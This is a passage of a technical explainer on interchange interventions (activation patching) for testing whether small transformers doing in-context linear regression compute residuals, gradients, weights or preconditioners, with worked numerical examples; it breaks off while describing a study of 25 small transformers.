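# Interchange interventions on continuous vector-valued variables such as residuals and gradients

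## What an interchange intervention tests, and the regression algorithms it is asked to find

An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis about which algorithm a neural network runs. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and lets the altered run continue. They then compare its output with the one the hypothesis predicts. The technique, which many papers call activation patching, is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks run.

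Researchers developed the method on algorithms whose intermediate variables have only a few possible values, such as whether two objects are the same. In a regression algorithm, these variables are prediction errors, gradients and matrices, and several steps of the method that are trivial for true-or-false variables don't work for them. This matters because small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) can learn to do regression on examples in their prompt, and researchers have proposed specific numerical algorithms for how they do it.

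### A test with three digits

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test using a network that outputs the sum of three digits, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first computes S1 = x + y and then computes output = S1 + z. These variables and equations form the high-level model. The model is causal, meaning that one can override a single equation, for example by setting S1 to a chosen value, and compute what follows.

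The high-level model outputs 6 for the base input (1, 2, 3) and 15 for the source input (4, 5, 6). The intervention sets S1 to 9, its value under the source input, and leaves z at its base value of 3. The model then outputs 12, which is the counterfactual output.

The experimenter then does the same to the network, after guessing which site holds S1, for instance a group of hidden units in one layer. The network runs on the base input (1, 2, 3), but the site's values are replaced with those from the source run, and the remaining layers compute as usual. An output of 12 supports the guess. If the output stays at 6, the exchange had no effect, and if it jumps to 15, the site probably carries the whole sum, including the third digit. The 1,000 possible inputs give a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the network and the high-level model agree on all of them, the site plays the same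 role in the network as S1 does in the model.

A probe, a small model trained to predict a quantity from hidden states, cannot establish this. Geiger and colleagues construct an adder with three hidden units that hold x + y, x + y + z and z. Its output copies the second unit. A probe reads x + y off the first unit without error, but nothing downstream depends on that unit, so exchanging its value leaves the output at 6. The altered network gives the counterfactual output only when the first two digits have the same sum in both inputs, which is true of 6.7 per cent of the million pairs.

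That percentage is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of the first unit: the share of base and source pairs on which the altered network gives the counterfactual output. For a set D of pairs,

IIA = (1/|D|) · (number of pairs (b, s) in D with altered network output = counterfactual output).

The adder never makes a mistake, yet it has an IIA of 6.7 per cent. A Stanford AI Lab blog post gives this gap as the reason to measure IIA, since task accuracy cannot reveal it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) notes that when base and source are the same input, the exchange changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

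The definition of "the same output" varies. For language models, it usually means that the most likely next token is the correct one (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026, *Whose Effect Is It?*). In *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating the right site, the definition depends on the task. The paper adds that a high IIA supports a hypothesis on the tested pairs but does not establish that the hypothesis holds exactly.

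### Exchanging part of a state

Copying whole units assumes that the network gives each variable units of its own. Nothing in training enforces that. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, built a tiny network on which the assumption fails. Its two inputs are 0 or 1 and it computes logical AND. The hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

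h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2

h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

and the network answers "true" when h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above zero. It is right on all four inputs.

Suppose the hypothesis is that h1 holds the first input. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the counterfactual output is "true", because replacing the base's first input with the source's gives (1, 1). Copying h1 from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false". The test fails even though the network does store x1, along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which involves both units.

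The repair is to exchange a direction, or a subspace of several directions, in place of units. Write h_b and h_s for the states at the site in the base run and the source run. Tanyel and Ayvaz define the subspace exchange as

h_b becomes h_b + P Pᵀ (h_s − h_b),

where the columns of P are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and they are perpendicular to each other. It is easiest to read from the right. The bracket is the difference between the two states. Pᵀ extracts the coordinates of that difference inside the subspace, one per column, and P turns those coordinates back into a vector of full size. Adding the result gives the base state the source's value inside the subspace and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone. In the AND network P is the single column (0.94, 0.34). The two states differ by exactly that vector, so the base state becomes (0.60, 1.28), the sum comes to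 0.08, and the answer is "true", as predicted.

If P has as many columns as the state has dimensions, P Pᵀ is the identity matrix and the formula copies the entire state, which is called whole-state patching. *ReFT* (2024), which uses the same operation to fine-tune language models, writes it as b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb), with R in place of Pᵀ. The right direction is easy to see from the weights in the AND example, but in a real network the experimenter has to search for it, usually by gradient descent on the results of many exchanges. This procedure is called distributed alignment search.

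### Regression inside a prompt

In-context learning is a network's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. In-context linear regression is a version simple enough to analyse. The prompt contains n pairs (x_i, y_i), where x_i is a vector and y_i a number, followed by a query x_q without its target. Each y_i is the dot product of x_i with a weight vector shared by the whole prompt, and the network has to output the dot product of x_q with that same vector. In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024), the weight vector and the inputs come from normal distributions. Each prompt has its own weight vector, so a network cannot memorise it and has to work out the answer from the examples. The question is what procedure it uses to do this.

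Most of the candidate procedures improve a guess w in steps. Three quantities describe a step. The residual of example i is the target minus the current prediction:

r_i = y_i − w·x_i.

The loss is half the average squared residual. Its gradient with respect to w is minus the average of residual times input:

g = −(1/n) Σ r_i x_i.

Plain gradient descent replaces w by w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η sets the step size. A preconditioner is a matrix A that multiplies the gradient, so the update becomes w − ηAg. The matrix can stretch the step in some directions, shrink it in others, or rotate it.

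A small example shows how a preconditioner can help. The prompt contains x_1 = (1, 0) with target 2 and x_2 = (0, 2) with target −2. The weights (2, −1) fit both targets, so the correct prediction for the query (1, 1) is 1. Starting from w = 0, the residuals are 2 and −2 and the gradient is (−1, 2). A plain step with η = 0.5 gives w = (0.5, −1). The second weight is exact, but the first is only a quarter of its correct value, so the prediction for the query is −0.5, which has the wrong sign. The loss is four times as curved in the second direction as in the first, so no single η gets both weights right in one step. Multiplying the gradient by the matrix A, which has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal, and taking a step with η = 1 gives w = (2, −1) and the correct prediction.

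This A is the inverse of the average of x_i x_iᵀ over the examples. When that inverse exists, a single step from any starting point reaches the ordinary least-squares solution. Gradient descent and least squares therefore belong to one family and differ in the preconditioner. The looped-transformer paper notes that inverting a matrix takes a transformer a lot of computation, while gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to the ratio of largest to smallest curvature, and each step takes up a layer.

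A preconditioner can also be stored in the network's weights. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves that when a single layer of simplified, linear attention is trained on random regression problems, the best possible weights perform one preconditioned gradient step, with a preconditioner adapted to the distribution of the inputs. An interchange intervention cannot change this matrix, because it is the same in the base and source runs. Least squares requires a matrix that depends on the inputs in each prompt and therefore differs between runs.

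### One gradient step in one attention layer

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a transformer can carry out a gradient descent step, using a simple construction with one attention layer. Much of the later work starts from this construction.

A transformer keeps one vector per token, and every layer adds its output to that vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, a name unrelated to the residuals r_i. In an attention layer, each token computes a key, a query and a value as linear functions of its vector. Token j receives a weighted sum of the values of all tokens, including its own, where each weight depends on how well that token's key matches j's query. Standard attention passes the matches through a softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The construction uses linear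 self-attention, which omits the softmax, so each weight is just the dot product of key and query.

What such a layer can compute is rather limited. It multiplies the input by itself three times, once each through key, query and value, and Hagiwara (2025), in *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning*, points out that a gradient step fits this mould only if the prompt has a suitable layout. The layout of von Oswald and colleagues puts each example into one token, e_i = (x_i, y_i). (They also show that when inputs and targets arrive as separate tokens, an earlier attention layer can copy them together.)

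Let w be the starting guess, which the construction stores in the value matrix. The layer then works like this.

1. The key of token i is (x_i, 0) and the query of token j is (x_j, 0). Both matrices keep the input and erase the target, so the match between the two tokens is x_i·x_j.
2. The value of token i is (0, w·x_i − y_i), which is (0, −r_i). The values carry the residuals with the sign reversed.
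3. Token j collects the sum over i of −r_i (x_i·x_j), and an output matrix scales the sum by η/n. Since (η/n) Σ r_i x_i is exactly the change Δw that a gradient step makes to the weights, the layer adds −Δw·x_j to the y entry of token j.

The layer thus changes each example's target from y_j to y_j − Δw·x_j and leaves the input x_j unchanged. The old weights fit these new targets exactly as well as the new weights would fit the old ones, so the layer takes the step without storing new weights. If the starting guess is zero, the y entry equals the current residual both before and after the step.

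The layer updates the query token in the same way. Its y entry starts at −w·x_q and ends at −(w + Δw)·x_q, so reversing the sign gives the updated prediction. The query token must not contribute its own key and value, or the layer would treat it as another example. For a single layer, this problem doesn't arise if the starting guess for w is zero, because the query's y entry, and therefore its value, is zero.

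In the small case above, with η = 0.5, the values are −2 and 2. The query (1, 1) matches the two examples with strengths 1 and 2, so the weighted sum of the values is −2 + 4 = 2. Multiplying by η/n = 0.25 gives 0.5, and reversing the sign gives −0.5, the prediction of the plain gradient step. The y entries of the two examples change from 2 and −2 to 1.5 and 0, their new residuals. A second layer of the same kind would take the second gradient step from those residuals.

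The construction is useful for interchange interventions because it specifies where each variable is. The residual of example i is in the y entry of token i. The gradient exists only inside the attention layer, as the sum over examples of value times key before the queries act on it, and is not stored at any token. The updated weight vector w + Δw appears only in dot products with particular inputs. An experimenter who searches the query token's residual stream for the full updated weight vector would therefore not find it, even in a network built by hand to perform gradient descent.

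*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) showed that the one-step gradient descent construction is a global minimum of the training loss on its linear regression data, which makes it a likely result of training a one-layer linear network. For larger networks, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers instead follow a second-order method, which uses curvature as well as the gradient.

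### What goes wrong with real numbers

In the three-digit adder, S1 takes only 19 values across the 1,000 inputs, so many inputs share the same value. For example, 100 inputs have S1 = 9, including (4, 5, 6) and (9, 0, 2). If the base input has z = 3, the experimenter can swap one of these sources for another and see whether the output stays at 12. This directly tests whether the site carries the sum rather than the two digits that went into it. The combination of S1 = 9 and z = 3 also occurs in the ordinary run on (4, 5, 3). In regression, however, two random prompts have the same gradient with probability zero, so the experimenter won't find a second source with the same gradient by chance. The network has also almost certainly never processed the combination of a source's gradient with the rest of the base run.

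Real-valued inputs also make a check built into the theory ineffective. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define the meaning of an internal state as the value the high-level model computes on the input that produced it. If two inputs produce the same state but different values, this definition breaks down and the hypothesis fails. That can easily happen when the inputs are digits. But two prompts with real-valued inputs hardly ever produce the same state, so even a silly hypothesis passes this check, and the test depends entirely on what the network does after the exchange.

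In regression, it is harder to say when two outputs are the same. The AND network's output of 0.08 counted as "true" because any output above zero did. A regression network has no such threshold, so if the counterfactual output is 0.5 and the altered network gives 0.497, the pair counts as a failure. A network that runs the hypothesised algorithm to two decimal places could therefore have an IIA of zero. Counting outputs within some tolerance as equal raises the score, but the score then depends on the tolerance, and an error of 0.1 is large when targets lie between −1 and 1 and negligible when they run into the hundreds. The formal framework of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allows a distance between outputs in place of equality, but doesn't specify which distance to use.

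The last difficulty is that a vector has no preferred coordinates. A network can store a ten-dimensional gradient g as Bg, for any invertible matrix B, if later weights undo B. Von Oswald and colleagues note this sort of freedom in their own construction, where the key and query matrices matter only through their product, so recoding all the keys and making the opposite change to the queries leaves every output the same. We therefore generally can't expect to find the third component of the gradient in one particular unit.

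Exchanging the whole subspace avoids this problem, but a success doesn't show which direction stands for which component. For any rotation Q within the subspace, PQ(PQ)ᵀ = PPᵀ, so the exchange is the same whichever axes are chosen. A preconditioner adds another ambiguity. If A is an invertible matrix fixed in the weights, then Ag is g in another basis, and exchanging either one gives the same counterfactual output. The hypotheses that the model computes g and that it computes Ag predict different outputs only when A depends on the prompt. In that case, exchanging g gives the base run's A times the source's gradient, while exchanging Ag gives the source's A times the source's gradient.

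## Writing the algorithm as a causal model with real-valued variables

Before running an interchange intervention, the experimenter has to write the hypothesised algorithm as variables and equations. The three-digit adder had one obvious intermediate variable, S1, but gradient descent has at least three candidates: the residuals, the gradient and the current weights. Because they all belong to the same computation, the choice among them matters only when we intervene. The counterfactual output then depends on which variable we replace with its value from another prompt, so the choice determines what the experiment tests.

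### Two gradient steps

Take two steps of gradient descent from w(0) = 0. For t = 1 and t = 2 the equations are

r_i(t) = y_i − w(t−1)·x_i

s(t) = Σ r_i(t) x_i

w(t) = w(t−1) + 0.5 s(t)

and the output is w(2)·x_q. The vector s(t) is the gradient with its sign reversed, times the number of examples. Both prompts below have two examples, so exchanging s(t) amounts to exchanging the gradient. Each step has its own copy of every variable because Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction*, define interchange interventions only for models without loops.

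The query is (1, 2) in both runs.

| | Base run | Source run |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) and (0, 1) |
| Targets | 2 and 1 | −1 and 3 |
| s(1) | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Weights w(1) | (1, 0.5) | (−0.5, 1) |
| Second-step residuals | 1 and 0.5 | −1.5 and 2 |
| s(2) | (1, 0.5) | (−1.5, 0.5) |
| Weights w(2) | (1.5, 0.75) | (−1.25, 1.25) |
| Output | 3.0 | 1.25 |

Now give the base run one variable from the source run and recompute everything that depends on it.

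- **Second-step residuals.** The base run keeps its inputs and w(1) = (1, 0.5), but its residuals become −1.5 and 2. Then s(2) = −1.5·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 1) = (−1.5, 2), w(2) = (0.25, 1.5) and the output is 3.25.
- **First-step weights.** w(1) becomes (−0.5, 1). The base run recomputes its residuals from its own targets: 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and 1 − 1 = 0. Then s(2) = (2.5, 0), w(2) = (0.75, 1) and the output is 2.75.
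- **Second-step gradient.** s(2) becomes (−1.5, 0.5), which the base run adds to its own w(1). Then w(2) = (0.25, 0.75) and the output is 1.75.

So if an altered network outputs 2.75, that's a success for the weights hypothesis and a failure for the other two, although under all three, the network runs the same two steps of gradient descent.

The gradient is a weighted sum of the residuals, but exchanging it carries over different information from the source. A residual is a single number that the base run multiplies by its own input, whereas the gradient already contains the source's inputs. The order of the source's examples therefore matters when we exchange the residuals but not when we exchange the gradient. If we swap the source's two examples, its output is still 1.25 and its gradient is the same, so exchanging the gradient still gives 1.75. But the residual 2 is now multiplied by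 the base input (1, 0) and −1.5 by (0, 1), so the prediction for exchanging the residuals drops from 3.25 to 1.5. Reordering the source's examples is thus a simple way to tell the two hypotheses apart.

One could also exchange the final weights w(2). With these prompts, that gives 1.25, which is the source's output. Exchanging a site that holds the finished answer would give the same result, so the two runs need different queries to distinguish the final weights from the answer.

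### When different hypotheses predict the same output

Building a pair by keeping the inputs x_i the same and changing only the targets removes the differences between the three hypotheses.

Suppose the source has the same inputs as the base, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with targets 0 and 3. Its first-step weights are (0, 1.5) and its second-step residuals are 0 and 1.5. Replacing the base's first-step weights with the source's changes the base's second-step residuals to 2 and −0.5, so w(2) = (0, 1.5) + (1, −0.25) = (1, 1.25). Replacing the base's second-step residuals instead gives w(2) = (1, 0.5) + (0, 0.75) = (1, 1.25). Both interventions give an output of 3.5.

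This holds for any targets. Let c be the step size (0.5 above), and let M = Σ x_i x_iᵀ and b = Σ y_i x_i for the base run. The source run has the same inputs, so it has the same M, but it has its own b′. Starting from zero, the first step gives w(1) = cb in the base run and cb′ in the source run.

Exchanging the weights starts the second step from cb′ and uses the base targets:

w(2) = cb′ + c(b − cMb′) = cb + cb′ − c²Mb′.

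Exchanging the residuals starts the second step from cb and uses the source's residuals, whose weighted sum is b′ − cMb′:

w(2) = cb + c(b′ − cMb′) = cb + cb′ − c²Mb′.

The two expressions are the same. Any further steps also agree, because they start from the same w(2) and use the same inputs and targets. Intervening on the gradient gives the same result too, since with shared inputs the source's residuals produce the source's gradient. The experimenter therefore can't distinguish the three hypotheses with any number of such pairs.

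The proof requires equal step sizes, but the starting point doesn't have to be zero as long as both runs share it. With a first step of c₁ and a second of c₂, the two values of w(2) differ by (c₁ − c₂)(b′ − b), so a network that takes a small step and then a large one would allow a test even with shared inputs. The result also applies only between the first and second steps. Exchanging w(2) and exchanging the third-step residuals lead to weights that differ by c(I − cM)(b′ − b), which is usually not zero. In a network with only two equal steps, the experimenter has to vary the inputs.

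Another overlap occurs at the first step, where each example's residual equals its target in every run because w(0) = 0. A site that holds one also holds the other, so an exchange there can't show whether the network has subtracted a prediction. A successful exchange shows only that the network uses its targets, which any network that solves the task must do.

The equations do leave one choice here. As written above, the second-step residual is the target minus the new prediction, so the targets enter the computation twice. We could equally well update the old residual:

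r_i(2) = r_i(1) − 0.5 s(1)·x_i.

In an ordinary run the two versions agree. If we give the base run the original source's first-step residuals, −1 and 3, they don't. In the first version the base targets return at the second step, and the output is 3.25. In the second version they never return, and the output is 3.75, exactly as if we had replaced the targets themselves. A high-level model therefore needs its arrows as well as its variables. (The 3.25 matches the earlier result for second-step residuals by accident, since the final weights are different. One pair of prompts is never enough.)

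### Where the variables are in a linear-attention network

The construction by von Oswald and colleagues, in which one linear-attention layer performs one gradient step, uses the second version. Each layer overwrites the tokens' y entries, so the original targets are gone after the first layer. Running the construction on the two prompts shows what each exchange means in an actual network.

After the first layer, the y entries at the two example tokens are the residuals, and the y entry at the query token is the current prediction with its sign reversed. These entries are 1, 0.5 and −2 in the base run, and −1.5, 2 and −1.5 in the source run.

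The residuals are spread over the context, one number per example, so a search at a single position can find at most one of them. To exchange them, the experimenter copies the y entries of all the example tokens at once and leaves the query token alone. The second layer then changes the query's entry from −2 to −3.25, and reversing the sign gives the predicted 3.25.

Copying the complete states of the example tokens, including their inputs, gives 1.75. This matches the prediction for the gradient because the second layer now computes its whole sum from the source's values. The same site can therefore support two hypotheses, depending on how much of the state the experimenter copies. This shortcut works only just before the last layer, because any later layers would also use the source's inputs, and the result would no longer match an exchange of one step's gradient.

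Exchanging a gradient at any layer requires replacing the sum of value times key inside the attention computation. In the construction, only the bottom row of this value-key matrix is non-zero, and it equals −s(t). The experimenter records the matrix in the source run and must substitute it in the base run for every token, including the examples. If the experimenter replaces it for the query token alone, the examples keep their old residuals, and the later steps continue as if the exchange had never happened.

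Ordinary code may never form this matrix, since it can match each query with the keys first and add up the values afterwards. The result is the same, but there is no matrix to exchange until someone rewrites the layer. Softmax attention is harder still, because its attention weights depend non-linearly on the query, so the sum doesn't split into one matrix times the query. Von Oswald and colleagues argue that two softmax heads, one subtracted from the other, can approximate the linear version. In that case, the gradient would exist only approximately and across two heads.

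The weights are not stored anywhere. The source run contains the products of w(1) with the source's inputs, but exchanging the weights requires the products of w(1) with the base's inputs. Here the example tokens would need y entries of 2.5 and 0, neither of which occurs at any example token of the source run. Copying all three y entries after the first layer is not equivalent to exchanging the weights, although both give 2.75 for this pair. With the query (1, 1) in both runs, exchanging the weights predicts 1.75, while copying the y entries gives 0.75.

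The weights after t steps, w(t), are the sum of the first t updates, so replacing the value-key matrix in each of the first t layers with the one from the source run has the same effect as exchanging w(t). For w(1), only the first layer's matrix needs replacing. The example tokens then get the entries 2.5 and 0, the query token gets −1.5, and the second layer produces 2.75.

Some networks do store the weights. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025), the transformer's task is to output the weight vector itself. It writes its intermediate results as extra tokens, each holding the weights after one more gradient step, and computes the next vector from the latest one and the examples. An experimenter could therefore exchange w(1) by swapping one vector at one position. So where to intervene on the weights depends on the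 network as well as the algorithm.

### Preconditioners

With a preconditioner A, the update becomes w(t) = w(t−1) + A s(t). In the example, A is 0.5 times the identity matrix. Ahn and colleagues place the preconditioner in the product of the key and query weights, with one matrix per layer. After training, each layer's matrix is the same for every prompt.

Such a matrix is a variable with only one value, so the counterfactual output is always the base output. Exchanging the value of an unused unit also leaves the output unchanged, so the hypothesis "this unit holds the preconditioner" would score an IIA of 100 per cent for that unit even though it is false. Choosing different prompts doesn't fix this, because the matrix is the same for every prompt.

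The experimenter can edit the weights. Suppose they change A in both layers from 0.5 times the identity to a diagonal matrix with entries 0.5 and 0.25. The high-level model then predicts w(1) = (1, 0.25) and w(2) = (1.5, 0.4375) for the base prompt, and an output of 2.375 instead of 3.0. If the edited network also outputs 2.375, that supports the claim that this part of the weights acts as the preconditioner. This isn't an interchange intervention, since there is no source run. Geiger and colleagues call an intervention hard if it sets a variable to a constant and soft if it replaces the variable's equation with another one. Editing A is a soft intervention, and their theory covers both kinds.

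Exchanges become useful again when the preconditioner depends on the prompt. Newton's method, for instance, uses the inverse of Σ x_i x_iᵀ, computed from the prompt's examples. A milder case is GD++, the variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues use to describe their deeper trained networks. Each layer updates the targets and also multiplies every input by H = I − γ Σ x_i x_iᵀ, with a small constant γ. When the next layer takes a gradient step on the transformed inputs, H enters once through the keys and once through the queries, so in the original coordinates the step has H² as an additional preconditioner.

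For the base prompt with γ = 0.1, H is 0.9 times the identity, and two steps give an output of 2.81. The source's H has rows (0.9, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.8). If the base run uses the source's H but keeps its own residuals and inputs, the predicted output is 2.52. The difference is small, but it makes the hypothesis testable. Like the gradient, H exists only inside the attention layer. The upper rows of the value-key matrix hold the sum Σ x_i x_iᵀ, which the layer's output matrix then scales by −γ, and the bottom row holds the gradient. Exchanging only the upper rows in the first layer transfers the source's H without its gradient.

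### Which changes of scale and basis are harmless

The construction stores the query's current prediction with its sign reversed, but this doesn't count against the hypothesis, because interchange interventions give the same result under any fixed invertible encoding that the later layers undo. Suppose the high-level variable is u and the network stores v = T(u), where T is such an encoding. Copying v from the source inserts T(u′), where u′ is the source's value. The later layers turn it back into u′, so the output is the same as if we had exchanged u directly. T can be a change of sign, a rescaling, a rotation or a non-linear function, such as cubing every residual. Geiger and colleagues prove more generally that re-encoding a causal model invertibly leaves every result unchanged if its interventions are re-encoded to match.

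The gradient is usually defined as an average over examples, while s(t) is a sum, so the factor between them depends on the number of examples. If both prompts have two examples, the factor is fixed and the high-level model can contain either one. If the source has four examples and the base has two, exchanging the sum produces an update twice as large as exchanging the average. The two versions are then different hypotheses, and interchanges between prompts of different lengths can distinguish them.

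The experimenter must also exchange the whole variable. For the second-step vectors above, (1, 0.5) in the base run and (−1.5, 0.5) in the source run, exchanging only the first component gives an output of 1.75. The sum and difference of the components describe the same vectors equally well, but exchanging only the sum gives 1.125. Neither output is more correct, since the gradient has no preferred axes. Exchanging both coordinates gives 1.75 in either description.

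Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, determine the limits of this freedom. They divide a network's coordinates into blocks, one for each high-level variable. Any invertible change within each block, followed by any reordering of the coordinates, preserves every high-level model that can be built on those blocks, provided the experimenter tracks where each block's coordinates went. Every other re-encoding breaks at least one such model.

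Their example of a failure uses two binary variables. A network's first slot stores whether exactly one of x1 and x2 is true, and its second slot stores x2. Setting x1 to false requires copying the current value of x2 into the first slot. The value to insert depends on the rest of the state, so the intervention is not a plain replacement.

The same thing can happen in the regression example. Suppose one block holds w(1) and another holds the second update, 0.5 s(2). Exchanging the second block gives 1.75, as before. If the second block instead holds w(1) + 0.5 s(2), no information is lost, because subtracting the first block recovers the update. But exchanging the second block now inserts the source's final weights, and the output is 1.25. The theorem does not say that every mixture causes such a failure. Zaghw and colleagues also give an example in which one particular high-level model still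 holds after two blocks are mixed, but an experimenter can't count on that.

Changes of basis in the inputs need more care because they affect the variables differently. Ahn and colleagues note that inputs often come in an arbitrary basis. Suppose a network replaces every x_i with Wx_i, where W is invertible, and then runs gradient descent. The residuals for given predictions are scalars and stay the same, while the gradient is multiplied by W and the weights by the inverse of Wᵀ. A plain gradient step in the new coordinates is then a preconditioned step in the old ones, with preconditioning matrix WᵀW. Plain gradient descent on transformed inputs and preconditioned gradient descent on the original inputs are therefore the same hypothesis, and interchange interventions can't distinguish them.

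### Variables with infinitely many values

All of this fits the formal definition of a causal model. Geiger and colleagues require only that each variable have a non-empty range of possible values. That range can be the real numbers or a space of vectors.

Their most elaborate example, a model of bubble sort, also has infinitely many variables. Bubble sort passes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. For every pass and every position, the model has one variable for the current entry, one for the result of a comparison, and one for the number the algorithm is carrying along. Each entry can be any positive integer, or a blank if the list is too short to reach that position. The model therefore covers lists of any length and any number of passes.

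Geiger and colleagues then simplify the model in three stages. First, they drop the comparisons and the carried numbers, leaving only the list after each pass. Next, they merge the variables for each position across all passes into a single variable, whose value is the entire history of that position. Together, these histories must form a valid run of bubble sort, so they constrain each other in both directions and the simplified model contains loops. Finally, they replace each history with the number it settles on. The resulting model turns an unsorted list into a sorted one.

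Gradient descent allows the same simplification. Merge all the steps and keep only the weights on which they settle. Those weights satisfy

w = w + 0.5 Σ (y_i − w·x_i) x_i,

an equation in which w depends on itself, and its solutions are the least-squares weights. At this level, gradient descent and Newton's method are the same model whenever both converge to the same weights. The simplification is legitimate, but it discards exactly what an experimenter would want to know. It also doesn't describe a network that stops early. For the base prompt, the least-squares prediction is 4, while two gradient steps give 3.0. To test for gradient descent, one has to keep the steps separate.

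The bubble-sort example shows that infinite ranges are consistent with the theory, but an experimenter needs more than that. Its values are integers, so different lists can easily share an intermediate value, whereas prompts with real-valued inputs almost never do. It also involves no neural network and no interchange intervention. Another example in the same work uses real numbers. In it, a small model finds the larger of two numbers through continuous intermediate values, which Geiger and colleagues collapse into one true-or-false variable for whether the first number is at least as large as the second. A residual can't be collapsed this way, because every change in its size changes the prediction.

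Real-valued variables have infinitely many values, so nobody can test every interchange. The graded version of the theory therefore includes a probability distribution over interventions. The degree of agreement depends on this distribution, which the experimenter has to choose, just as they choose the variables.

An experimenter can set w(1) to any vector in the high-level model, but the construction that Geiger and colleagues use for interchange interventions gives a meaning only to network states that some input produces. If the experimenter computes a convenient weight vector and writes it directly into the network, they need a separate reason to believe that the resulting state represents that vector.

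## Choosing the values to insert: copied from another run or computed

To test whether a site holds a weight estimate w, the experimenter has to give the site a new value, say 0.5. They can find a prompt for which the algorithm computes w = 0.5, run the network on it and copy the site's state from that run. Or they can find a formula that gives the state for each value of w, compute the state for 0.5 and write it into the site. Strictly speaking, only copying is an interchange intervention, since a computed state has no source run.

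Copying a state from another run requires no knowledge of the encoding, since the later layers decode the copied state as usual. The accuracy of a computed state depends on its formula, which usually comes from a regression on recorded states. If inserting a computed state produces the wrong output, either the hypothesis is false or the formula missed part of the encoding.

Computing the inserted state lets the experimenter vary w in equal steps across its range, whereas a copied state includes whatever else the source run stored in the same coordinates. A successful intervention also supports a stronger claim when the state is computed, because the experimenter has predicted the internal state as well as the output. Computing only the change combines some advantages of both methods. If ĥ(w) is the formula's state for the base run's value w, adding ĥ(0.5) − ĥ(w) to the base state changes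 the value to 0.5 and keeps everything the formula doesn't describe.

### Sampling pairs over the whole range

Random pairs of prompts cover a range of values poorly because large differences are rare. If w is uniform between −0.75 and 0.75, its values in two random prompts differ by 0.5 on average, and by more than 1 in only one pair in nine. It is better to draw the source's value first, evenly over the range, and then build a prompt with that value. This is easy in regression, because the experimenter already generates the prompts.

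It also works for vectors. Let s be the desired sum of residual times input at the first step, starting from zero weights. Choose any inputs for which M = Σ x_i x_iᵀ is invertible, and set the prompt's true weights to M⁻¹s. For s = (2, 1), the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) need weights (2, 1) and targets 2 and 1. The inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1) need weights (0.5, 1), which makes both targets 1, and the sum is again 1·(2, 0) + 1·(0, 1) = (2, 1). The two prompts have different inputs, targets and weights but the same first-step gradient. If a site carries that gradient and nothing else, either prompt must have the same effect as a source. (When M is nearly singular, the required weights can be far larger than any the network met in training, and those prompts should go.)

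Other quantities tend to change with the variable. In the one-dimensional task y = wx, a larger w means larger targets, so a site that carries only the size of the targets would respond to many of the same exchanges. Shrinking the inputs can remove this link. A prompt with w = 0.6 has the same targets as one with w = 0.2 if its inputs are a third as large, but then the inputs differ. No set of pairs can match everything, so the experimenter needs several sets that each hold a different quantity fixed. A set with shared inputs has some uses, but it can't separate residuals from weights in the two-step example above.

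### Why small changes prove little

Almost any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough range. If the source's value is close to the base's, the hypothesis predicts a small change in output, roughly proportional to the change in the variable, and the network's actual output also changes roughly in proportion. The test then compares two slopes at one point, and many wrong hypotheses have the right slope there.

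Suppose the hypothesis is that the network multiplies w by the query x, but it actually outputs 0.5w + 0.4x − 0.2. With a source weight of 0.42 and a base query of 0.52, the hypothesis predicts 0.2184 and the network outputs 0.218. Most experimenters would count that as a success. With a source weight of −0.6 and a base query of −0.5, the prediction is 0.3 and the output is −0.7. The gap is always (w − 0.4)(x − 0.5), so moving w ten times closer to 0.4 and x ten times closer to 0.5 makes it a hundred times smaller. At x = 0.5 the two formulas agree for every w, so the base queries have to cover their range as well as the source weights.

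*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It bounds how much the effect of exchanging one component depends on the state of the rest of the network. For a smooth network, this interaction is at most the product of the change in the component, the change in what reaches later layers by other routes, and the curvature of the later computation. If the later computation is linear over the relevant region, the interaction is zero.

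In one set of experiments, researchers copied each attention head's output between two prompts in both directions and ranked the heads by the size of the effect in each direction. When the prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, the two rankings for GPT-2 small, an early language model, had a correlation of 0.996. On a task of completing a sentence with the right name, where the prompts differed more, the correlation fell to 0.509, revealing interactions that the more similar prompts had hidden.

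For regression, this means reporting results separately for small and large changes. An interaction in the network does not indicate failure, because the hypothesis w·x also contains one. The question is whether the two interactions match.

### Setting the weight in 25 small transformers

*How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) is an early attempt to insert computed values. The researchers wanted to know which numerical method transformers use to predict a physical system, and first developed their approach on y = wx. They generated 5,000 sequences, each with its own w and 65 inputs, all between −0.75 and 0.75. The transformers had to predict the next y from the earlier (x, y) pairs and the new x. The study used 25 models, one for each combination of depth (one to five layers) and hidden size (2, 4, 8, 16 or 32), all with a single attention head and no layer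 normalisation.

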